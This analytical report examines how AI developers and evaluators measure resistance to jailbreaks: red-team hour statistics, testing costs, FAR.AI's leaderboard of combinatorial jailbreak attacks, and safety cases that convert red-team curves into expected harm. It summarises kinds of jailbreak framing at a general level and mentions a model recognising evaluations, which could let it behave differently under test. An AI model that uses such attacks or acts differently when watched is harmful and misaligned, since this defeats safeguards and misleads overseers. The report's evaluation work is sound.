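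A rough calculation can combine the two arguments. Let T be the number of hours that testers spend without finding a universal jailbreak, A the number of hours that real attackers will spend, and k the number of attacker hours that one tester hour is worth. If discoveries arrive at a constant average rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/T per tester hour. At the bound, the chance that attackers find a universal jailbreak is

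1 − e^(−3A/(kT)).

With T = 3,000 and A = 10,000, the upper bound on the chance that attackers succeed depends almost entirely on k, the number of attacker hours that one tester hour is worth. The bound is 63% if k is 10, about 10% if k is 100, and close to certainty if testers have no advantage. The true chance may be well below any of these. But the claim that a clean campaign is conservative because testers have inside access depends on the value of k, which developers have not measured.

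The calculation also overstates the testers' chances of finding a flaw. It treats every hour as an independent chance of discovery, although people on one team tend to share ideas, and Kaur would count a whole campaign as a single trial. OpenAI sees a benefit in using the same outside organisations for many launches, since they already know its systems and therefore work faster. However, an organisation new to the systems may be more likely to try something the regular testers have never considered.

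If testers find no jailbreak, the result is stronger evidence for a model's safeguards when they had inside access. The clean result for Fable 5 would therefore count for more if its testers had grey-box access. GPT-5.6's testers did find a jailbreak, and their inside access only gives a reason to hope that others will take longer. Once testers have found a jailbreak, the developer still has to show that ordinary attackers could not find it too.

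### What a campaign costs

No developer has published the full cost of testing before release, but the known quantities allow a rough estimate. The hourly rates and daily sales in the table are assumptions chosen to show the scale of that cost.

| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 700,000 A100-equivalent hours, as for GPT-5.6 | $1 to $2 per hour (assumed) | $0.7 million to $1.4 million |
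| Expert labour | 3,000 hours, one reading of "thousands" for Fable 5 | $200 per hour (assumed) | $0.6 million |
| Bounties | Winners of Anthropic's public contest in 2025 | Actual payment | $55,000 |
| Calendar time | Five weeks' delay | $1 million in sales per day (assumed) | $35 million in postponed sales |

Computing, labour and bounties together cost about $1.4 million to $2.1 million. Each extra dollar in the hourly rental price adds $700,000 to the computing cost. A company that owns its chips spends less cash, but it can't use those chips for other work during the tests.

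Bounties look like a cheap way to test safeguards. Anthropic's public contest cost about $15 in prizes for each hour that participants spent on it, because the company paid only those who got past the safeguards. However, an entrant with a valuable jailbreak might prefer to sell it or keep it, and a prize of this size may not attract the most skilled attackers.

Under these assumptions, the five-week delay is the largest cost. The true figure may be much lower, because some of the delayed sales will still happen and testing can overlap with other preparations. It could also be higher if a rival launches first. Either way, a developer has more reason to cut testing short to save time than to save on the red team's fees.

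Some of the burden continues after release. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and it admits that this carries "real costs" with customers.

Retesting for each release multiplies the cost. OpenAI published five cards in 131 days: the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026, the GPT-6 Astra card about two months later, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26 and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Five campaigns as long as the private teams' work on GPT-5.6 would take about 180 days if they ran one after another. At the prices above, they would cost roughly $7 million to $10 million, not counting delays.

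Reusing old test results for a closely related model is risky, partly because some safeguards depend on the individual model. OpenAI, for example, has to train and tune its probes separately for each model. Safety training can also get worse between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of severe biology prompts, slightly down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, though it got better at answering harmless biology questions. SecureBio found a much larger drop in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose direct predecessor had refused everything on the same benchmark.

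OpenAI's cheaper solution is regression testing, in which it replays jailbreaks it has already fixed. Every developer should do this, because it catches fixed jailbreaks that have started working again. But a collection of old jailbreaks is a static attack, however large it grows, so it can't replace a new search for jailbreaks.

### Who can afford to test

A leading developer can afford to spend a few million dollars on testing per release. That would be a large sum for a small company or a university group, though some useful tests cost far less.

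The prices of Fable 5.2 give an idea of what an outsider would pay. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt that uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.6 cents, so 200,000 attempts cost $11,200. Running the models that write the attacks and judge the answers would add to that. A university could probably pay for a study on the scale of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*.

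Long hacking tasks cost much more because the model processes its earlier work again at every step. A run of 200 steps that averages 50,000 input tokens per step uses 10 million tokens, or $80 at full price. Trying one jailbreak on 100 such tasks would cost $8,000, and comparing 50 jailbreaks would cost $400,000. Discounts for repeated input could reduce this considerably, but outsiders can still afford to test single answers much more easily than the long attacks that OpenAI considers most dangerous.

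Some tests require the developer's help as well as money. SecureBio's most important finding depended on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off, which only OpenAI could provide. AISI also needed OpenAI to share the monitor's reasoning and the policy wording. Uninvited testers don't get this help and may lose their accounts after too many suspicious requests.

The developer therefore largely decides who can run the most informative tests, when testing starts and which version the testers see. SecureBio kept control of its methods and published its findings after the release, which limits the developer's influence. But an evaluator that criticises a company too sharply might reasonably worry about losing access to the next model. A legal right of access for a few qualified testers would remove that worry and would be a small burden on developers compared with a delay.

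### When developers stop

A red team can always search for another week, so the developer needs some reason to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their reasons in general terms. Neither company's safety framework sets how many hours must pass without a successful attack, or how low the attack success rate must be, before testing ends.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after mitigating the jailbreaks that its outside testers had reported, without waiting for a round of testing in which AISI found none. It had other grounds for release. In its tests, the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets on its own. An attacker would also have to get past several barriers, and defenders would benefit from having the model early. OpenAI started with strict blocking, kept red-teaming after launch and set up a rapid-response team. These are reasons to think a jailbreak would do limited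 harm, but they don't show that jailbreaks had become hard to find. AISI's experience suggests they were still not hard to find for experts with inside access.

Anthropic had a cleaner test result for Fable 5, but it too made a comparative case for release, arguing that its safeguards and monitoring together made the risks "comparable" to those of models already on the market. It predicted that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it planned to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. That plan is reasonable if monitoring works, but red-teaming for jailbreaks before launch tests only part of it. The developer would also need to measure how long it takes to detect and stop a successful attack.

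For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did not wait for its latest round of red-teaming to finish before announcing that the safeguards were good enough.

A developer could instead announce a rule before testing. The rule might require 200 hours of expert testing on the final version without a universal jailbreak, with the count restarting whenever testers find one. GPT-5.6 would have had trouble passing, since AISI often needed only hours to find one. Fable 5 might have passed if enough of its testing covered the final version.

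Even under this rule, a developer that keeps restarting the count will sometimes pass by luck. Suppose experts find a universal jailbreak every 100 hours on average, and each fix blocks only the jailbreak they reported. The system would go 200 hours without one being found about 14% of the time. Over five tries, its chance of passing at least once would be about one half, even though the safeguards had not become any harder to break. The developer would therefore have to publish the failed counts along with the clean one.

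At $200 an hour, 200 hours of expert work costs $40,000, and five people can finish it in a week. The uncertain launch date is a bigger problem than the expense. If the red team finds a universal jailbreak at the end of the week, the developer has to fix it and test for another week, and can't know how many more weeks will follow.

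## Standardised tests that price a jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, runs the same attacks on every model, which avoids the differences between pre-release campaigns. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, the figure needed for an effort margin in dollars. The estimate depends heavily on which attacks FAR.AI included and how it counted their cost.

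### From 67 building blocks to 1,500 attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which wrap the harmful request in a framing such as a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 strengthen the framing, for example with a false claim of authority, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Even with at most one transformation per attack, the blocks can form more than 100 million combinations.

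FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built 500 more from blocks that tend to work. The researchers ran all 1,500 against each model through its ordinary paid interface. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers.

The researchers used 360 harmful requests to test the attacks, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they worked in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as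 a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on 75% of them. This process loses few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

Automated judges decided which attempts had succeeded. When people checked 600 responses, the judges had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology they missed a third of the real successes. If they missed that share for every biological attack, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average and would not count as universal. The true miss rate must be lower for some attacks, because the judges' scores qualified ten biological jailbreaks as universal on the older model Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in hacking, where the judges missed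 11% of successes.

### Results for four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table counts an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked across every domain, but the technical report does not support this, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model. FAR.AI got the $58 figure by dividing what it spent on the model by 63, which implies a total of about $3,700.

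The expert's attacks were much more effective than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. Both kinds of attack mostly did best in the same domains, so experience made it quicker to exploit weaknesses that a random search could also find. The average costs therefore overstate what an experienced attacker with the same toolkit would pay.

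Grok 4.5 sometimes answered requests without a jailbreak. The researchers put each request to the models ten times in plain form, and Grok answered 15 of the 180 most technical requests at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none. A separate ranking by F5, a company that sells security products, also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not*, 2026).

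These results date from July, before the release of models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model and to revise the attacks as techniques change.

### The price formula

An average cost treats 63 variations on one trick the same as 63 different tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a methodical attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak. This attacker tries candidates in random order, tests each on 8 requests, and runs a longer test of 103 requests on those that pass. A test of that length can usually distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

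cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test. V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries about V/W candidates on average to find one that passes both. R is at least 1 and rises when the successful attacks resemble each other.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, R is 1.5, and of 1,000 candidates, 100 pass the short test and 20 would pass both tests. The attacker works through 50 candidates, with an average of 17.5 attempts on each. Multiplying those 875 attempts by R and by 2 cents gives a cost of about $26. Without the short test, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the cost would be about $155. FAR.AI's results show a similar saving, with a universal chemical jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costing an estimated $102 with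 the short test and $719 without it.

The factor R is harder to justify. If someone draws attacks at random from a fixed pool, the average wait for a first success depends on how many of them work, not on how similar they are. Similarity matters more after the developer responds, since one fix may block all the similar attacks. R therefore makes more sense as a penalty for lack of variety than as part of the cost of a first jailbreak.

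The two ways of calculating cost can rank the same model's domains differently. The launch post gives $24 for a hacking jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and calls hacking the model's weakest domain. Under the formula, a hacking jailbreak costs $206, more than one for chemical weapons ($102), radiological and nuclear weapons ($136) or explosives ($164). A developer deciding which domain to fix first would choose hacking based on the launch post, but not based on the formula.

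### How finding nothing becomes $14,000

If no attack works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues replace W with about 3, the upper limit that the zero-failure bound explained earlier gives for 1,000 failed attacks. The attacker would then have to try at least 1,000/3, or about 333, candidates on average. The researchers estimate that this would cost at least $14,200.

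That figure does not clearly follow from the formula. At about 41 cents per attempt, 333 candidates with 103 attempts each would cost roughly $14,200. But the methodical attacker drops nearly all failing candidates after eight attempts, which would reduce the cost to about $1,100. Timm and colleagues report the same bound for both attackers and for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology, although the price of an attempt should differ between models. They do not publish that price, so outsiders can't recalculate the bound.

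This affects FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking the models varied "over a hundredfold". Without the short test, the median cost across Grok 4.5's five domains is $925, and a bound of $14,200 is only about 15 times that. The difference between 63 jailbreaks and none is much firmer evidence than either ratio.

Even a correctly calculated bound would apply only to the average cost. If 0.3% of the candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost. The bound also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. The labour of building a toolkit would add to the real cost.

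### A minimum standard without a maximum

FAR.AI used the same attacks to write its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires safeguards to stop any known or easily discovered attack of these types from reliably producing usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons.

Timm and colleagues argue that this floor can be set now, even though nobody can yet say what level of protection would be sufficient. To show that its protection is sufficient, a developer would need a detailed model of the risk and of the attackers, who vary widely and look for the weakest point. Setting the floor only requires comparing developers. If some already sell products with defences that stop a common attack, a rival that fails to stop it could do better. FAR.AI also wants a shared floor, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another.

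A model that fails the test therefore has a weakness that known methods could have prevented, but passing shows only that a model resisted common static attacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave likewise described the test as a minimum that any deployed model should meet, and explained that it leaves out adaptive attacks.

This is a sensible way to work without a definition of "enough", but it has drawbacks. The standard compares safeguards with other safeguards, so it would be too low if every developer's were poor. A model can also fail without being very dangerous, because the researchers checked whether its answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct or gave an attacker any uplift. They plan to assess this in later versions.

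Meeting the floor may also take longer than the argument implies. Timm and colleagues write that developers can meet it simply by adopting published defences, yet they attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Once developers start training against these 67 blocks, a pass will also become weaker evidence that a model can resist unfamiliar attacks. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, which should reduce this problem for a while.

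### Opposite findings on GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing before the July 9 launch, often within hours. Eight hours of expert labour would cost $1,600 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. A developer trying to show protection against an attacker with $5,000 would therefore pass by FAR.AI's figure but fail by AISI's.

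The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but AISI found one in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

One possible explanation is that the two groups attacked different systems. FAR.AI tested the released version after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, so those jailbreaks might no longer work. But this doesn't explain the whole conflict well, because OpenAI had also improved the system after earlier rounds, and AISI broke it again each time.

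Adaptation is a better explanation, because AISI's testers could learn from each failure, while FAR.AI's attacks stayed fixed. Timm and colleagues write that adaptive methods are particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. They left these methods out because searching separately against each model would have been too expensive. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues also support this explanation.

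AISI's inside access probably helped as well, but its effect is hard to separate from that of adaptation. A tester who sees the classifier's verdict on every attempt gets much more information than one who sees only a refusal. Some adaptive methods need no inside access, including one that AISI's Xander Davies and colleagues developed, so ordinary attackers can adapt too, though perhaps more slowly. A skilled team with ordinary access to the released version could measure any difference in speed.

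The tasks also differed, which makes the conflict harder to explain. FAR.AI scored written answers in a chat, whereas some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks, which give the safeguards many more chances to intervene.

The two findings are therefore compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 1,500 common attacks, which helps against people who copy jailbreaks from forums, but AISI's result suggests that it would not have resisted a skilled team for long.

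### Computing operations, gaps and other units

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort of a jailbreak in computing operations. Its starting point is that success rates can hide differences in effort. If one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts records a 100% success rate against both. Cryptographers have long measured the computation needed to break a system instead.

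A model with N parameters takes roughly 2 × N × L operations to process a text of L tokens. The researchers add up these operations for the target model and any model that helps write the attack. They then report the average computation spent per request by the time half of the requests have succeeded. If fewer than half succeed within ten attempts, they record the figure as infinite, although an eleventh attempt might have been enough.

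This unit can reverse a verdict. In one experiment, they used a gradient attack on Qwen2.5-7B and on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a smaller model with extra safety training:

| Model | Requests unlocked within ten attempts | Trillions of operations to unlock half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 189 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 400 |

The smaller model is safer by success rate, but the larger one takes more than twice as much computation to break. Each step against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.75 times as much computation as the same step against a 4-billion-parameter one, so most of the difference comes from the model's size and little from its safeguards. Whether size should count depends on the attacker. Someone running an open model pays for the computation, while a customer of a commercial service pays the listed price, which may have little to do with size. An attacker can also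 develop the attack on a cheaper model and transfer it, though in this study a transferred attack worked on only 15% of requests.

The type of attack matters as much as the unit. The safety training behind Qwen3-4B-SafeRL reduced a prompt-rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%, so no single price can describe both changes.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, compares a model's safety under normal conditions with its safety under attack. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". To calculate it in version 0.5 of the benchmark, MLCommons gives the system an ordinary safety test, repeats the test with publicly known jailbreaks, and subtracts one score from the other.

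Suppose one model gives safe answers to 99% of harmful requests normally and 89% under attack, while another scores 70% and 65%. The second model's gap is half as large, at 5 points rather than 10, but it is less safe in both conditions. The gap shows how much of a model's apparent safety disappears under known attacks, but readers also need to see the starting score. It doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs.

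The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical misuse, it gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second, neither of which is many for a determined attacker.

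None of these units measures how much harm a successful jailbreak would allow. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating the severity of individual jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to use. A $58 jailbreak that reveals textbook chemistry would presumably score well below a $5,000 one that completes an attack on a hospital.

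A price per jailbreak also doesn't measure how often safeguards block harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. In FAR.AI's data, Fable 5's outer filters blocked all the plain harmful requests before the model could answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical ones and left the model to refuse the rest. The leaderboard does not test how many harmless chemistry questions Fable 5's filters would also have blocked. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, so a developer can't improve its position just by setting its classifiers to block more requests.

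## Safety cases that turn test results into expected harm

A red team may report that a jailbreak costs $14,000 or takes seven hours to find, but the developer still has to decide whether that makes the safeguards strong enough for release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies the need for a threshold on such measurements for a given level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could derive one by converting red-team results into an estimate of expected harm and comparing it with a limit set beforehand. This method is the strongest proposal so far for a risk margin that testing could confirm or refute.

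### The claim and the attackers it covers

The developer in the example claims that, with safeguards in place, the expected harm from its model stays below a threshold T, which can be a number of deaths or an amount of money per year. A developer whose policy promises "low" risk therefore first has to state how much harm per year counts as "low".

The example covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice makes an "attempt" by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must argue separately that the model could not push the risk above T in any other way, for instance by helping a well-funded group.

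Experts on the threat then write a set of harmful requests covering what such a novice would need, from early planning to the final steps, in realistic proportions. The staff who build the safeguards do not see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but it has to demonstrate that it trained the model to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real ones.

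### From red-team hours to a curve

Each red-teamer tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible, in any order and any wording. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. One red-teamer's curve might show 5 requests after 20 hours and 12 after 60. The curve is more informative than a report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because it includes partial successes.

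Bans would constantly interrupt the testers, so the developer measures their effect separately. In the main test, the system notifies a red-teamer when it would have banned the account and adds a penalty to their recorded hours. The penalty is the average time a second red team takes to open a new account despite identity checks. If that takes 10 hours, each ban adds 10 hours. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

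The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could complete the whole set of requests before the next patch, but a real attacker has other work to do and can use only a few answers a day. To account for this difference, the developer also patches the safeguards during the test whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests.

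Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends the trend to more requests than the testers fulfilled. This extrapolation is a weak point because a trend drawn from narrow jailbreaks can't predict when somebody will find a universal one. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because extrapolating is difficult.

### How delay becomes risk

The next step is a model of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers persist. The expected harm per year is

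R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below T.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose attackers with an unprotected model would make Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take them r/Q. If getting past the safeguards for those r requests takes an extra time E(r), which the red team's curve supplies, then

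p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some will have given up by then.

An example with invented numbers shows why the shape of the curve matters. An attacker needs 200 answers and can use 10 a week, so the project takes 20 weeks with an unprotected model. If each answer needs its own jailbreak and each jailbreak takes four hours, the safeguards add 800 hours, or 20 full working weeks, for a total of 40 weeks. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 weeks but only 5% for 40, the delay prevents five out of six attempts that would otherwise have been completed. But if 40 hours of work yields a universal jailbreak, the project takes 21 weeks, and nearly all of the 30% will still finish it.

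This makes some encouraging results less reassuring. The AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold increase in the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, but its testers still needed only about seven hours. An attacker who could match that would lose one day from a project lasting months. A novice would presumably need far longer, so the delay depends heavily on the ratio of attacker hours to tester hours. That ratio hasn't been measured, and the results of testing before release depend on it too.

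The model also assumes that a fixed number of independent attempts start each year and that attackers ask the same questions in the same order whether or not they have to get past safeguards. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

### When the margin shrinks after release

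A safety case written on launch day would soon be out of date, so the developer also commits to three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T. After release, it keeps testing, using red-teamers who search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as real attackers might. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed T, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or restricts access to the model.

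The month is arbitrary, and Clymer and colleagues describe how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate many attempts that start at random times, then introduce a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. From then on, attackers progress as fast as they would with an unprotected model. In their illustration, expected harm takes three months to rise above T, which leaves time for a one-month response.

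That delay exists because the imagined attacks take months. An attacker who needs only a few answers, or can do serious damage in a few days, would finish before the developer reacted. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. This particularly limits the method's use in assessing hacking risks, because capable models can now carry out long parts of an intrusion by themselves.

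### A worked example

Replacing the curves with three numbers makes it easier to see what drives the result. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 500 people a year want to use a model to cause a catastrophe, 2% of them get past the safeguards, and 1% of those succeed because of the model's help. The expected number of catastrophes is

500 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1 per year,

or one per decade. If the limit is 0.2 per year, the risk margin is 0.1. The developer can also work backwards from the limit. With the other two inputs fixed, up to 4% of attackers could get through before the expected number reached 0.2. A red team would then have a pass mark before it started, which the companies' policies do not provide.

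Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak online and the 2% becomes 50%. The expected number rises to 2.5 per year. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after one month, the total for that year is about 0.3, which is above the limit. Blocking it after three days would keep the total near 0.12. This simple calculation assumes that attackers can use the jailbreak at once, whereas the attacks in Clymer and colleagues' simulation are slow.

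The table changes one input at a time, to a tenth and to ten times its original value.

| Input | Range tried | Expected catastrophes per year | Highest share that may get past safeguards | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers per year | 50 to 5,000 | 0.01 to 1 | 40% to 0.4% | Expert judgement, with some data on detected misuse |
| Share who get past safeguards | 0.2% to 20% | 0.01 to 1 | 4% throughout | Red-teaming |
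| Chance of catastrophe after getting past | 0.1% to 10% | 0.01 to 1 | 40% to 0.4% | Expert judgement, with some uplift trials |

Each input affects the result equally, so a very precise red-team measurement can't make up for a poor guess at the number of attackers. If the two inputs that rest mainly on judgement are at the top of their ranges, the model meets the limit only if no more than 0.04% of attackers get through, but if both are at the bottom, it would meet the limit without any safeguards.

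The pass mark in turn determines how much testing the developer needs. If testers were no more skilled than attackers, the developer would need about 75 independent testers, all of them unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of attackers succeed. For a pass mark of 0.4%, it would need about 750. More skilled testers would provide stronger evidence per person, but only if the developer knew how much more skilled they were.

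Ratios between estimates of expected harm are much more reliable than the estimates themselves. The shared jailbreak multiplied expected harm by 25, and would have done so whether there were 50 attackers or 5,000. A developer can therefore use this method to compare two sets of safeguards, or to decide which jailbreak to fix first, even if nobody trusts the absolute figure, but the decision to release the model still depends on that figure.

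### Whether testers resemble attackers

Red-teamers differ from attackers in that they work for money, usually obey the law, and may get bored. Clymer and colleagues argue that testers don't have to resemble attackers as long as they are better at getting past safeguards. The developer they describe hires people with a record of doing so, pays large bonuses for success, and replaces those who do much worse than the others. Testers can't own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a release. They also get at least as much information about the safeguards as an attacker would have.

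This is a good answer for the typical novice, but the safety case requires only that red-teamers be more competent *on average*, and the danger may come mostly from a few unusually talented or lucky attackers. In the worked example, all the risk comes from the 2% who get through. A developer would need to compare its testers with the best of the 500, and a hobbyist with an original idea might outperform a professional.

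The model could also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this unlikely for the models of early 2025 because those models could not, they argue, deceive their testers reliably enough. That argument has since weakened, as OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations. A developer would therefore now need direct evidence about whether its model behaves differently when tested.

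### Shared techniques and unknown numbers

Attackers copy each other, so their successes are not independent, and a test before release can badly misjudge the average share of attackers who get through. The expected number of catastrophes depends only on that average, so copying does not by itself invalidate it. Suppose the red team correctly measures 2%, but there is a 5% chance that a shared jailbreak created after the test will raise the share to 50% for the whole year. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.5, or 0.22, and more than half of that comes from the possible jailbreak.

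Clymer and colleagues reply with the simulation and continuous testing. They argue that the developer does not need to predict when a jailbreak will appear if it can show that it would respond in time. That is a fair reply for slow attacks if the developer notices the jailbreak. The developer might miss one that an attacker keeps private, because it would not appear on a forum or a black market.

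The number of attackers is harder to estimate, but a developer can at least calculate how many it would take to exceed the limit. In the worked example, it would take 1,000. Reviewers can then debate whether there are that many, which is a more specific question than whether the safeguards are "strong". Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) provides some evidence through case studies of misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But such reports cover only the people Anthropic caught, and the most successful attackers are the least likely to be caught.

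The model may also affect how many people attempt an attack. If it makes an attack seem achievable, it could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, while a reputation for strong safeguards could discourage others. The example safety case holds the number of attempts constant, so a developer would have to choose a figure high enough to include the people the model attracts.

Choosing a pessimistic value for every unknown can greatly overstate expected harm, because the inputs are multiplied together. If three inputs are each ten times too high, the estimate is 1,000 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies without good reason. Developers would also probably change a calculation that blocked every release.

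### Who chooses the limit

No experiment can show how much expected harm is acceptable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives aviation as an example of an official limit. American rules require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. For AI, California's SB 53 sets the minimum size of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but does not set an acceptable probability of one.

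Choosing T is a political decision because most of the people a biological attack would harm never agreed to the risk, and many of them don't use the product. A safety case separates the choice of limit from the evidence that a model meets it, though it doesn't solve this problem. A legislature could set T and leave the developer to argue that its model's expected harm stays below it. Two people who disagree about T could also use the same red-team curves and see exactly where their conclusions differ.

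Expected harm may be the wrong thing to limit, though. Under a limit of 100 expected deaths a year, 100 near-certain deaths every year count the same as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, and many people would consider the second much worse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that rare, extreme attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of harm above a certain size. A developer could use the same risk model to report both that probability and the expected harm.

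### Attempts to measure the missing inputs

For hacking, researchers can use existing crime as a baseline for estimating the harm a model would add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. For several kinds of attacker, it multiplies the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each success. It then estimates the added harm from a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten trials. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public.

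That figure implies about $67 billion of added harm a year from a public release. But the estimate of existing cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone would change the 1.5% to between about 7.5% and 0.75%. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. They also use the $1 billion from SB 53 as a limit on annual harm, although the law applies it to a single incident. Their calculation gives auditors a quantity to measure, such as how often monitoring misses an attack, but it does not show that any existing safeguards are good enough. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to produce a number.

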